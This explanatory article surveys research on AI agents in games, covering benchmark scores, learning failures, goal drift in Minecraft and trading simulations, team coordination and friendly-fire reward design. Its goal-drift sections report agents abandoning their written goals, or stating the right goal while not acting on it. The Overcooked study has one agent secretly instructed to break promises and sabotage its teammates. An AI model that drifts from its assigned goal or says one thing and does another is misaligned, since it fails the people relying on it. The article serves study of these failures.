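By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra needed a provider adapter for its perfect score. Smaller models still did badly, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%.

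Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes a claim from the spring by Julian Togelius and his colleagues that a language model facing an unseen game meets "almost certain failure". These results show that this is no longer true of small puzzle games. But Togelius and his colleagues propose a much broader test, in which an agent would have to win the 100 most popular games on a store such as Steam in roughly the time a human needs, without training on any of them. ARC Prize also points out that its own games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of the real world.

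### Why practice doesn't always help

An agent that misunderstands a game might improve by playing it again. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju et al., 2026) compared how people and language-model agents change with practice in three games: Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and CircleCat, where the player builds walls to trap a cat. Each game has a tempting bad habit. In Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which often leaves them with poor moves later.

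The researchers measured how often players avoided this habit. They selected positions where the tempting move was clearly worse than the best one, then counted how often the player chose something better than the tempting move. A player who did so in 7 of 10 positions would score 0.7.

People generally improved within their first ten games. In Four in a Row, all 12 participants came to match a strong program's moves more often, and in CircleCat, all 9 got better at cutting off the cat's escape routes. Guo and colleagues also ran four "self-evolving" agents, which save and reuse lessons from past games, over 128 episodes. These agents sometimes improved for a while but often slipped back. The researchers read through the failures and arranged the causes in four levels.

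| Level | What the agent fails to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Work out what a move will do to the board | Getting wrong where a piece will land in Four in a Row |
| Evaluation | Compare moves by their later consequences | Walling off the square nearest the cat while other exits stay open |
| Proceduralisation | Turn a stated principle into a check on each move | Writing "preserve mobility" but not using it to reject moves |
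| Experience integration | Change its play lastingly after many games | Running out of good moves late in Othello again and again |

Errors at the lower levels lead to errors at the higher ones. An agent that incorrectly predicts the next board will also compare moves incorrectly, and it may then save a false lesson. This could explain why some agents discuss strategy well but play badly. The levels come from a qualitative reading of the traces, so they are more useful for diagnosing failures than for estimating how often each one occurs.

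Giving agents better lessons only partly solves the problem. Epoch AI, a research group, had three models play the card game Earthborne Rangers ten times while taking their own notes. It then gave them a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21, still well below the 20 or so that an expert human achieved. The models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) predate GPT-6, and stronger agents may make better use of such a guide.

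### Facts the agent never looks up

An agent can also understand the rules but have an outdated picture of the game. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Civilization VI, a strategy game in which players build rival empires and which can last 300 turns or more. The agents played through 76 tools that return text. A human player sees the map, the scores and many warnings without trying, but these agents learned only what they requested. *CivBench* calls this difference the sensorium effect.

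A rival can win the game by several routes, such as science or religion, and the agents have a tool that shows how close each player is to winning. According to their written guide, the agents would know only what they looked up and should use this tool every 20 turns. They used it every 30 to 75 turns, and no more often towards the end, when a rival was most likely to win.

The agents lost 20 of 23 games. In all 20 losses, the tool would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in 8 the agent didn't use it during the last 20 turns.

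| Model | Defeats | No check in the last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 |

Checking might not have saved them, since the agent did check in the other 12 defeats. There were also too few games for the differences between the models to mean much. The experiment does show that an agent can miss a fact even when it has access to it and a written reminder to look for it. A harness could avoid the problem by displaying the most important warnings automatically, but Andrews and colleagues have not tested this.

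### A wrong goal learned in training

Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents ran past the coin to the end of the level because they had the wrong goal from the first step of every test episode. They had not misread the level or forgotten an instruction, since nobody had given them one. More memory or a better map would only have helped them pursue that wrong goal.

A language-model agent is usually given its goal in writing, which makes this exact failure less likely. Training may still leave it with preferences that can compete with the instruction. The clearest sign that an agent has lost its goal is that it pursues the right goal for a while and then stops.

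### From diamonds to a castle

The smallest form of drift is failing to carry out a plan. Agents in the Civilization study kept a diary, and Andrews and colleagues checked whether they did what they had written. They scored a completed plan as 1, a partly completed one as ½ and an abandoned one as 0. After ten turns, average scores ranged from 48.2% to 65.8% across models. One of the neglected plans was to check victory progress. Agents may have dropped some of the others for good reasons, but the score doesn't distinguish forgetting a plan from sensibly changing it.

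Andrzejewski saw a more complete change of purpose in his Minecraft experiment. The agent had to fill a marked area 100 blocks long, 100 wide and 320 high with diamonds. One building command can fill at most 32,768 blocks, so the job takes about a hundred commands. The harness always kept the written goal at the top of the agent's context, the text the model reads before each action. Below the goal, it kept only the last ten actions.

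At first the agent placed only diamond blocks. At about action 14 it started placing diamond ore, and at action 22 it filled an area with gold ore. Over the next 20 actions it moved on to glass and other materials, and seemed to be building a castle out of valuable blocks.

In Andrzejewski's explanation, the drift begins by chance. A language model picks each word, or part of a word, partly at random, so it will occasionally write "diamond_ore" where "diamond_block" was far more likely. That action then enters the history as an example of what the agent does, which makes another odd choice more likely, and each new one makes the agent drift further. The ten-action window does not prevent this, because the ore from action 14 was still visible when the agent chose gold at action 22, and by the time it disappeared, newer deviations had taken its place.

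This is plausible but doesn't fit everything he saw. Random slips should begin at different points in different runs, but the drift began at roughly action 14 in several trials, shortly after the earliest actions start to leave the window. Losing those examples might therefore matter too. The instruction was also loose, telling the agent to be creative and to maximise diamonds "in every way possible". Since diamond ore yields diamonds in Minecraft, the ore may have been a reasonable reading of the goal, though gold clearly wasn't.

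Andrzejewski added a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to restate the goal. It had no memory of its earlier reviews, so it could not get used to the castle. Successes rose from 0 of 5 to 5 of 5, but he had also tightened the prompt between the first runs and the last, so the reminders may not explain all of the improvement.

He writes that the reminder model completely eliminated goal drift, but also that it "struggled to recognize subtle goal drift". These claims are not quite consistent, though both could be true if the model missed the early signs and caught the later ones. An agent that places some gold can still replace it with diamond, and the final count would still show a success.

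### Measuring drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift under more controlled conditions. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund, with a written goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other. Over 30 trading quarters, the agents received news and emails that favoured the opposite goal but contained no instruction to switch to it. For instance, an agent told to cut emissions might read investors' complaints about poor returns.

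The researchers compared each agent with a baseline run that had no such pressure:

drift = φ_b − φ_e, or 0 if this is negative

φ_b is the share of available money the agent put into the right stocks in the baseline run, and φ_e is the share under pressure. An agent that put 80% of the money into the right stocks at baseline and 60% under pressure had a drift of 0.2.

All four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted from their goal. With a simple statement of the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The environmental appeals may have been more persuasive, but the models drifted in both directions, so a fixed preference cannot fully explain the drift. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only one, and to ignore the other completely, reduced drift in every case.

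Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the stronger wording and measured drift from the money held in each group of stocks at a given time:

drift = ½ − ½ × (right stocks − wrong stocks) ÷ total budget

If the whole budget is invested, the drift score is the share in the wrong stocks, so an agent that corrects its mistake can bring its score back to zero. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

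Menon and colleagues then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. The written goal had not changed, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

This is better evidence for Andrzejewski's mechanism than his own experiment, because the researchers changed the history and kept the instruction the same. Bad examples in the context can evidently pull a model away from a goal it would otherwise follow. In ARC-AGI-3, however, keeping more history helped. A long record helps an agent that uses it to test its theories, but it can mislead one that treats past actions as a pattern to continue. Deleting or shortening the record is also risky, since GTAGym agents lost their goal when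 their history was summarized.

Some agents knew the right goal but did not fully act on it. In another test, agents had instructions to reduce emissions for a time and then switch to profit. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental ones they already held. An observer who checked only their statements or only their purchases would have missed the problem.

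A model's general obedience to its instructions did not predict how well it would resist inheriting drift. When a user message directly contradicted the written goal, Qwen3-235B kept to the goal more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the models that readily inherited drift. Menon and colleagues also tested agents in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest. An inherited history affected agents quite differently there than in the trading simulation, so a drift score from one environment may be a poor guide to how the same model will drift in another.

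## Why do teams of agents fail to coordinate?

An agent on a team can know the game, keep to its goal and still fail, because the value of its move depends on what its teammates are doing at the same time. Two defenders can chase the same intruder while another intruder slips past, or fifty settlers can wait for one of them to approve a job. In games with weapons, teammates may also hit each other.

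### Two good habits that don't fit together

Suppose two agents in the nine-square grid, one at A1 and one at C3, have to swap places. The wall at B2 leaves them two routes, through A3 or through C1. If both agents travel clockwise, or both travel anticlockwise, they take different routes and complete the swap, which scores 1. If one travels clockwise and the other anticlockwise, they enter the same route from opposite ends and block each other, which scores 0.

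In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself. Each training run settles on one direction, more or less by chance, and the resulting agent always scores 1 with its own copy. In cross-play, an agent plays with partners that somebody trained separately. If a share p of the training runs settle on clockwise, two agents from different runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.5 when p = 0.5. The average score therefore halves, although every agent is fully competent. With n equally good and equally likely conventions, the average is 1/n. A researcher who tests only in self-play will see a perfect score and miss the problem.

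In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues released a version of Overcooked, a game in which players share a small kitchen and deliver soups. The agents they trained through self-play did very well with each other but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play did better with people.

The second experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. A hint can carry extra meaning if both players share a code, and agents trained through self-play are very good at inventing codes. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues found that strong agents scored about 24 out of 25 when paired with copies of themselves, but less than 3 when paired with agents from other runs of the same algorithm.

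A training method called other-play stops an agent from relying on arbitrary choices. In the simplest example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine identical levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents usually pick one of the nine, and then match a partner they haven't trained with about one time in nine. Other-play agents pick the tenth, because it is the only lever that such a partner could also single out. The method raised cross-play scores in Hanabi considerably. It cannot help in the swapping game, where neither direction stands out.

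Language-model agents can avoid some of this by talking. When four Gemini agents beat Minecraft, one proposed a division of labour within about ten minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. But those agents ran on the same model, as do most teams in recent experiments, so their success is closer to self-play than to cross-play. Copies of one model are likely to find the same choice obvious. It is much less clear how well agents from different developers settle on a convention.

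### Who earned the reward?

Other failures begin in training, when a whole team receives a single reward. Each agent's learning algorithm must then estimate how much that agent's actions contributed to the reward, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

Suppose two agents in the grid both receive +5 when either reaches the exit. The first already knows the way, so the second receives 5 even if it stands still. If the second tries something new, it may get in the first agent's way and lower the reward, so it will learn to do nothing. The team's score can still be high even though one member contributes nothing. Peter Sunehag and colleagues encountered this problem in 2017 and called the inactive agent a "lazy agent".

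One remedy is to reward each agent for the difference it makes:

Dᵢ = R(what the team did) − R(the same, but with agent i doing nothing)

In the example, the first agent gets 5 − 0 = 5 and the second gets 5 − 5 = 0. The second agent's reward becomes negative if it blocks the first. The subtracted term is the reward in a situation that never happened, so the designer has to rerun the simulator or estimate it.

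Sunehag and colleagues instead had the algorithm learn a separate value for each agent's actions and add these values to get the team's value. This works when the agents' contributions add up, but it cannot represent the swapping game. Matching directions are worth 1, so the two clockwise values must sum to 1, as must the two anticlockwise values, giving a total of 2 for all four. But mismatched directions are worth 0, so each pair of one clockwise and one anticlockwise value must sum to 0, giving a total of 0 for the same four values.

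### When a partner's mistakes hide the best move

A learner can also try its half of the best joint action and then abandon it because its partner was not yet doing the other half. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Savani and Tuyls, 2019) explains this with the Climb Game. Two players each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the amount in the table.

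| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Player 1: B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Player 1: C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is for both players to choose A. Early in training, though, they choose roughly at random. Player 1 then earns on average (11 − 30 + 0) ÷ 3, or about −6.3, from A, about −5.7 from B and about 1.7 from C. Player 2 also earns the most on average from C, so both players move to C and earn 5.

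From there, Player 1 discovers that B earns 6 against a partner who plays C. Once Player 1 switches to B, Player 2 can earn 7 by switching too. They stop there because a player who tries A alone gets −30. If Player 2 splits its other choices evenly between B and C, Player 1 will prefer A only when Player 2 chooses it more than about 61% of the time. This is called relative overgeneralisation.

Random exploration makes coordination harder to learn as teams grow. If each of n agents independently tries a random action with probability ε, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1, that is 19% for two agents and 52% for seven. The larger the team, the less often an agent sees what its action is worth when none of its teammates are acting at random.

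If each agent judges an action by the highest reward it has ever produced, both will choose A, because A with A gives 11, but this optimistic method fails when rewards are partly random. In a second version of the game, B with B gives a reward of 14 half the time and nothing the other half. The average is still 7, but optimistic agents prefer B because they judge it by the 14.

Palmer and colleagues turned this dilemma into a longer game, the Apprentice Firemen Game, in which two firemen on a grid must work together to put out a fire. Civilians can wander into their paths and block them, which adds randomness. Each fireman eventually makes an irreversible choice, and the two choices together decide the outcome, much as in the Climb Game.

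Hysteretic and lenient learners are two existing kinds of partly optimistic learner. Hysteretic learners adjust their estimates less when a result is worse than expected than when it is better. Lenient learners ignore many bad results at first, but fewer as an action becomes familiar. Both kinds mostly learned good joint policies when the firemen could see each other while choosing, but settled for worse ones when they could not.

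The researchers' algorithm learns the range of total rewards that normally follows each choice when the partners do not clash, and discards episodes outside that range. A −30 caused by a partner's experiment then no longer counts against A. With this change, agents consistently learned the best joint policy in both layouts, with and without random rewards.

This works because the partner is also learning and will eventually stop making the mistake. An agent that has learned to disregard such losses might do badly with a stranger who keeps choosing B, because −30 is then the normal result. The experiments paired agents that had trained together, so they do not show whether this happens.

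### A commander, an auction or neither

Most language-model agents do not learn from a shared reward while they play, but their teams still have to decide who does what. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) compares three ways of deciding this in a simulation where four flying defenders protect a region for 40 seconds against two or four intruders. A defender stops an intruder by flying into it, which also puts the defender out of action. To stop four intruders, each defender must therefore hit a different one.

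Each agent consulted a small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, once a second, while ordinary control software did the flying. The simulation paused during each call. In the first kind of team, one defender acted as commander and assigned everybody's tasks. In the second, each defender independently chose the task it rated highest. In the third, the defenders rated tasks in the same way but settled clashes by auction:

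1. Each defender lists the tasks it could do, which are to chase a known intruder, hold one of four stations or scout one of 16 areas.
2. It calculates a bid for every task, equal to the task's value minus its cost. The language model can adjust the bids within limits, for example by marking up to three tasks as preferred, which adds 0.2 to each.
3. The defender claims the task with its highest bid and sends the claim to its teammates.
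4. If two defenders claim the same task, the higher bidder keeps it and the other claims its next-best task.
5. Messages go out ten times a second and travel one link at a time, so the claims may need several rounds to settle. A second later, the defenders have new information and bid again.

For an intruder that a defender has just seen, and leaving out the small costs of changing tasks, the bid is

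1.2 + urgency × opportunity − 0.15 × (distance ÷ 25) − 0.5 ÷ (1 + active teammates)

Urgency is higher when the intruder will soon reach the region. Opportunity is 1 if the defender can catch the intruder in time and lower if not. For example, suppose two defenders could both catch an intruder with an urgency of 0.8, one from 25 units away and the other from 50. With three active teammates each, they bid 1.725 and 1.575. Holding a station is worth at most 0.55, so without an auction both would chase the intruder. The auction assigns the chase to the nearer defender, and the other looks for another task. If the farther defender's model had marked the chase as preferred, its bid would have been 1.775 and it would have won, so the model's preference can change the outcome only when the bids are close.

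| | Commander | Independent | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a breach | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| Time a known intruder had no pursuer | 14% | 42% | 13% |
| Change in breach rate with losses in bursts (points) | +10 | +8 | 0 |
| Change with one defender sending false positions | +12 | +3 | +5 |
| Change with short-range radio | +18 | +12 | −2 |

The first two rows exclude episodes with false reports, which leaves 240 episodes per team. The difference between the commander team and the independent team is too small to mean much, but they failed in different ways. On a perfect network, at least two defenders on the independent team were doing the same task in 68% of the once-per-second checks. This never happened in the auction team's 2,035 checks.

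The commander also avoided duplication, but it assigned defenders to scout for intruders in only 16 of 39,077 tasks and otherwise tended to leave them at their stations. As a result, intruders went unseen for 59% of their active time, compared with 41% against the auction team.

A bad network hurt the commander most because it relies on receiving reports and sending orders. With short-range radio, only 61% of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived. A cut-off defender in the auction team could still act on its own bids, although duplicated tasks reappeared in 27% of checks. Of the commander's three increases in the table, only the one for short-range radio is clearly distinguishable from chance, and its 95% interval is wide, from 1 to 36 points.

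Central command is not necessarily worse, because at least part of the commander's weakness came from the model in charge. When Ullah and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as commander, intruders broke through in 8 of 60 episodes on the perfect network, compared with 15 of 60 for the small model. With false reports, the numbers were 4 and 22. They also cite an earlier comparison of four designs for robot teams, in which robots that settled everything by dialogue did worst. Their auction team did well because a fixed procedure resolved the clashes, so the models didn't have to reach agreement through dialogue.

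Giving the small model more control over its bids undid much of the benefit. When it could set the weights in the formula and reduce an intruder's value to zero, the auction team's breach rate rose from 15% to 53%. The model put too little weight on watching and scouting. With the same control, GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the small model did without it.

An auction cannot correct a mistake that every bidder makes. In a smaller test, the defenders also received a picture of each flying object, and the intruders' pictures showed drones built from stuffed birds. GPT-6.1 Sol had previously ignored few intruders, but it now ignored them in about 60% of its decisions, both as commander and as bidder. A one-sentence warning in the prompt reduced this to 25% for the commander and 0% for the bidders. The warning helped the small model much less. These tests used only five starting positions,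 but they illustrate how a team made of copies of one model may gain nothing from a second opinion.

### A cook who says one thing and does another

A teammate who talks cooperatively but acts otherwise is harder to deal with than a false report, which is at least visible as data. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) studied this problem in a four-player version of Overcooked, using GPT-5.4 mini for every player. Two players bring ingredients to the cutting boards, a third moves the slices to the pots, and a fourth tends the pots and serves. They have 180 seconds to serve as many soups as they can, and they chat while they work.

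In three-quarters of the episodes, Player 2 had a hidden instruction to misbehave about 30% of the time in one of three ways: promising one job and doing another, taking over other players' jobs, or leaving half-finished food on out-of-the-way tables. These three versions of Player 2 and a normal one each played 30 episodes with every combination of three kitchen maps and two versions of the other players' prompt, for a total of 720 episodes.

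The researchers divide the team's response into three stages.

To detect a failure, the team has to say that something is wrong. The players noticed broken promises and job-stealing within ten action steps of each other, but took roughly 30 steps longer to notice misplaced food. A broken promise is visible as soon as Player 2 moves, whereas a tomato on the wrong table only matters later, when another player has to walk further. Misplaced food also reduced the number of soups the team made the most.

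The team then has to correct the problem. Player 2's hidden instruction never changed, so the other players couldn't persuade it to act differently and could recover only by working around it.

| Player 2's behaviour | Teammates blamed Player 2 | Blamed Player 2 and described the problem in one message |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks promises | 90% | 61% |
| Takes others' jobs | 88% | 54% |
| Misplaces food | 97% | 31% |

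Blame alone did not help much. After detection, the serving rate clearly recovered when Player 2 broke promises but not when it misplaced food, even though teammates blamed it most often for misplacing food. In the useful messages, teammates tended to both name the culprit and describe the state of the kitchen, for example by pointing out that the tomatoes were already in the pot. In 48.3% of corrections for broken promises, the speaker changed its own plan to make up for what Player 2 had failed to do.

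Heo and colleagues conclude that combining blame and diagnosis in one message makes recovery possible. This is plausible, but they did not control which messages the players sent. A broken promise is easier to describe and to work around, so teams that sent such messages may have recovered partly because their problem was easier. The software also prompted players to speak when it registered a stall or a repeated action, without telling them the cause. A team without those prompts might take longer to notice trouble.

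A team also has to avoid suspecting innocent members. One version of the prompt asked players to point out bottlenecks, and a stronger version also told them to identify who was responsible. The stronger version helped in the hardest case, but it reduced the output of teams with no misbehaving member by 37.5%, because players who are looking for a culprit have less time to cook. Constantly looking for culprits is therefore worthwhile only if bad teammates are fairly common or very destructive.

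### Fifty settlers and a piece of bone meal

The team in the largest of these experiments failed even though nobody sabotaged it. *Agents in Games* (2026), a report by Y Combinator Labs with the start-up Olam Labs, describes a run called Civ50. The researchers put 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents into a Minecraft survival world for three hours and told them to build a thriving civilisation. The agents had a directory of names, private messages and shared files, but no assigned roles.

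Within 90 seconds, the agents had cut down almost every tree near the starting point. They also gained a leader, Ada, whom no one had proposed or elected. Hers was the first name in the directory, and Berliner Zeitung reports that 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to her. As in the lever game, one option stood out, and because the agents were all copies of the same model, most of them chose it. Ada wrote a settlement plan, and others began to ask for her approval.

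Then it got dark. A zombie chased down and killed an agent called Rafe, who had been mining coal. Vera killed a zombie and a skeleton while putting up torches, then took the bone meal she had made to the farm, where a spider killed her.

Press reports give different death counts. PlayGround.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft* mentions only 22 dead agents, while Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* gives 22 deaths for the first night and 34 for the whole run. The original report supports Ámbito's version, with 34 deaths, 22 of them before minute 20. Every agent that died came back and could die again, so these figures count deaths rather than individual agents.

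An agent that died lost only the items it was carrying, but the settlers still spent the following nights crowded into shelters and took on fewer risky jobs. After the third night, Ada told them to stop distant scouting and optional building, and to "idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks".

Y Combinator Labs attributes this caution to the deaths, but hunger may also explain much of it. Ada's order appears in a memo about food that opens with a hungry workforce as the main constraint. Her first plan had listed just six wheat plants, enough for two loaves of bread among 50 agents. Staying indoors saves energy in Minecraft, but it also leaves fewer agents to find food, so the retreat probably made the shortage worse.

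The settlers responded by keeping records, asking permission and assigning roles. An agent named Ines kept a ledger of who was hungry and which chest held which fish, and agents asked her before taking food. Others asked permission to clear grass. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant. Bram needed string for a fishing rod, so he wrote to 11 colleagues looking for some and finally killed a spider to get it. By the time he had made the rod, he was too hungry to walk to the water, so he gave the rod away.

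Some of the rules had a sensible origin. Ada once threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent called Noor, and a third agent, Esme, picked it up and ate it. After a review, the colony ruled that food should go into chests labelled with the recipient's name. Berliner Zeitung counts 7 messages containing the English word for throwing before this incident and 125 afterwards, 85 of them warnings. If 50 agents keep reminding each other of a rule like this, the reminders can easily take more effort than replacing the lost food.

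The agents sent about 5,900 messages. Ada alone received 616, according to Ámbito, or more than three a minute for three hours. An agent that must also eat, cook and guard a shelter cannot consider requests properly at that rate. The small model in the perimeter study gave orders similar to hers, keeping its defenders at their stations and almost never sending them scouting. Two cases in very different games are not enough to show that central planners are generally too timid.

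Civ50 ran only once, with one model. It was not repeated with safer nights, more food, a shuffled directory or fewer agents, so nobody knows which of these mattered. The goal was also vague, since it isn't obvious when a colony starts to thrive. The four Gemini agents that beat Minecraft died far more often and kept going, but they had a definite opponent to kill and only three teammates each to consult.

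### Teams against teams

The same researchers also had ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents play against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bed Wars, a Minecraft mode in which each team attacks the other's base and defends its own. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that the GPT agents made more aggressive and elaborate plans, while the Claude agents played defensively.

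A software bug prevented the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents identified the problem and told each other how to work around it, while several Claude agents concluded that blocks could not be broken. Only one agent needs to solve a problem if its solution reaches the whole team, but a wrong conclusion that nobody questions can disable every agent that accepts it.

The two models then played seven matches of Mindustry, a strategy game about building factories and defending them, with 50 agents on each side, according to 凤凰网's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026). GPT won six. The researchers describe the GPT team as a hive that divided tasks finely and messaged constantly, and the Claude team as one that had a single leader but made decisions fairly democratically. They think the hive suited a game that rewards fast reactions.

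With only seven matches, one of two equally good teams would still win at least six about 12.5% of the time. The teams also used different models, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from organisation and how much from the model. GPT-6.1 Sol's agents worked as a hive in Mindustry but backed Ada in Civ50, so how they organise themselves evidently depends on the game and the set-up, and perhaps on something as small as the order of names in a list.

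## Why do agents fire on their own side?

In a game with weapons, teammates who get in each other's way can also kill each other. Friendly fire, or harm an agent does to its own side, has at least four causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The agent may mistake a teammate for an enemy, and how easily this happens depends on what it observes. In the shooting game *ROAR*, members of a team share one character model, so an agent that plays from the screen has to recognise its own side by appearance. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026), an arena game for two teams of up to five, instead labels every visible agent as an ally or an enemy, which makes this mistake unlikely.

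An agent can also identify everyone correctly and still hit a teammate who is in the line of fire or too close to an explosion. In a mild version of this from Palmer and colleagues' firemen game, one fireman can fight the fire with an explosive, and the debris may hit a partner who brought a fire extinguisher but not one who brought a fire blanket.

Delay is a third cause, because a teammate may move into the line of fire after the agent looks and before it shoots. In a game that does not pause while the agent thinks, such as *ROAR*, a teammate running at 5 metres per second covers 40 metres during an eight-second decision. This kind of accident cannot happen in simulations that pause for the model, such as the one in the perimeter-defence study.

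Finally, the agent may judge the risk correctly and fire anyway because its reward function favors the shot. Better perception or faster processing would not prevent this.

### When a risky shot pays

Suppose a shot hits an enemy with probability 0.5, which is worth 1, and hits a friend with probability 0.1, which costs a penalty L. The expected reward for firing is

0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × L

If holding fire earns 0, an agent that maximises its reward fires whenever L is below 5. More generally, if an enemy hit is worth V, the agent fires when

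(chance of hitting a friend) ÷ (chance of hitting an enemy) < V ÷ L

A designer could raise L to reduce friendly fire, but L applies to every shot the agent considers. Suppose the agent can take four kinds of shot, each with a 0.5 probability of hitting an enemy. The probability of hitting a friend is 0 for a clear shot, 0.02 for a nearly clear one, 0.1 for a risky one and 0.25 for a crowded one. The agent stops taking crowded shots when L exceeds 2, risky ones when it exceeds 5 and nearly clear ones when it exceeds 25.

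| Penalty L | Shots fired | Enemies hit (average) | Friends hit (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 200 | 37 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 12 |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 3 reduces enemy hits by 50 and spares 25 friends, or two fewer enemy hits for each friend spared. Raising it from 10 to 30 reduces enemy hits by another 50 but spares only two friends. Whether that increase is worthwhile depends on how much the people who set the penalty value sparing a friend.

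In a longer game, the agent can also move until no teammate is in its line of fire. A penalty for friendly fire can teach it to do that, though the enemy may escape or time may run out before it gets a clear shot.

The penalty works less well against mistaken identity. An agent that is sure it is looking at an enemy puts the chance of hitting a friend at zero, so no value of L will stop it from firing. At best, repeated penalties in training teach it to be less sure.

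### Two aircraft and a two-point penalty

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct experiment on this trade-off, using simulated dogfights. Low-level policies fly and shoot, one for fighting and one for escaping. A commander policy tells each aircraft which to use and, when fighting, which enemy to attack. The fighting policy loses 2 points for destroying a friendly aircraft and 5 for leaving the map, but nothing for being shot down.

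The follow-up, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), kept the aircraft and the friendly-fire penalty, added a penalty for being shot down, and compared different rewards. In the simulator, every aircraft flies at the same constant altitude, and time usually advances in steps of a tenth of a second. The two types of aircraft are both modelled on the Dassault Rafale fighter.

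| | AC1 | AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed (knots) | 900 | 600 |
| Fastest turn (degrees per second) | 5 | 3.5 |
| Cannon range (km) | 2 | 4.5 |
| Maximum angle of the cannon's cone (degrees) | 10 | 7 |
| Chance that the cannon destroys a unit in the cone | 70% | 85% |
| Rockets in training | 5 | 0 |

The cannon threatens every unit inside a cone in front of the aircraft. If AC2's 7-degree figure is the full angle of its cone, the cone is about 550 metres across at its far end, so a friendly unit chasing the same enemy can easily be inside it.

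Each fighting agent observes only its nearest enemy and nearest friend, so in a team of more than two, a more distant friend could be in the cone without the agent knowing. In the two-against-two fights used for training, the agent does observe its only teammate. Mistaken identity can't explain friendly kills here, because the simulator identifies friendly aircraft for each agent. Slow decisions can't explain them either, because the simulator pauses while the agent decides.

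The reward for the fighting policy is

R_fight = R_k + R_d + R_fr + R_b

R_k is between 1 and 2 for destroying an enemy. R_d is −2 if an enemy destroys the agent, R_fr is −2 if the agent destroys a friend, and R_b is −5 if it leaves the map. The reward for a kill has two parts:

R_k = α + (c_max − c_rem) ÷ c_max

Here α is a scaled angle that is largest when the agent attacks from behind, c_max is the ammunition at the start and c_rem is what remains. Selmonaj and colleagues intended the second part to encourage efficiency. As printed in both papers, however, it grows as the agent uses up its ammunition, so it would reward the agent for firing more. This may be a misprint.

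The penalties were chosen so that one success and one failure would not add up to a positive total. That rule is sensible for events that have already happened, but an agent deciding whether to shoot weighs each outcome by its probability. If destroying an enemy earns 1.5 points and destroying a teammate loses 2, firing has a positive expected reward whenever the teammate's chance of being destroyed is less than 75% of the enemy's. With a 0.5 chance of destroying the enemy, the agent would accept a chance of up to 0.375 of destroying its teammate. This calculation leaves out later effects, such as having to fight on alone, but it suggests that the two-point penalty permits quite dangerous shots.

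### Punishing the victim and sharing the reward

Selmonaj and colleagues tested two alternatives to this reward. The first also takes 2 points from an aircraft shot down by its teammate. Under the original formula, an agent lost points only when an enemy destroyed it, so it had little reason to stay out of a teammate's line of fire.

The second alternative gives each agent part of its teammates' rewards:

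Rᵢ + ρ × (sum of the other teammates' rewards), with ρ = 0.5

In a two-aircraft team, the shooter loses 2 points for a friendly kill and the victim loses 1. A kill worth 1.5 points also gives the partner 0.75, even if the partner didn't help.

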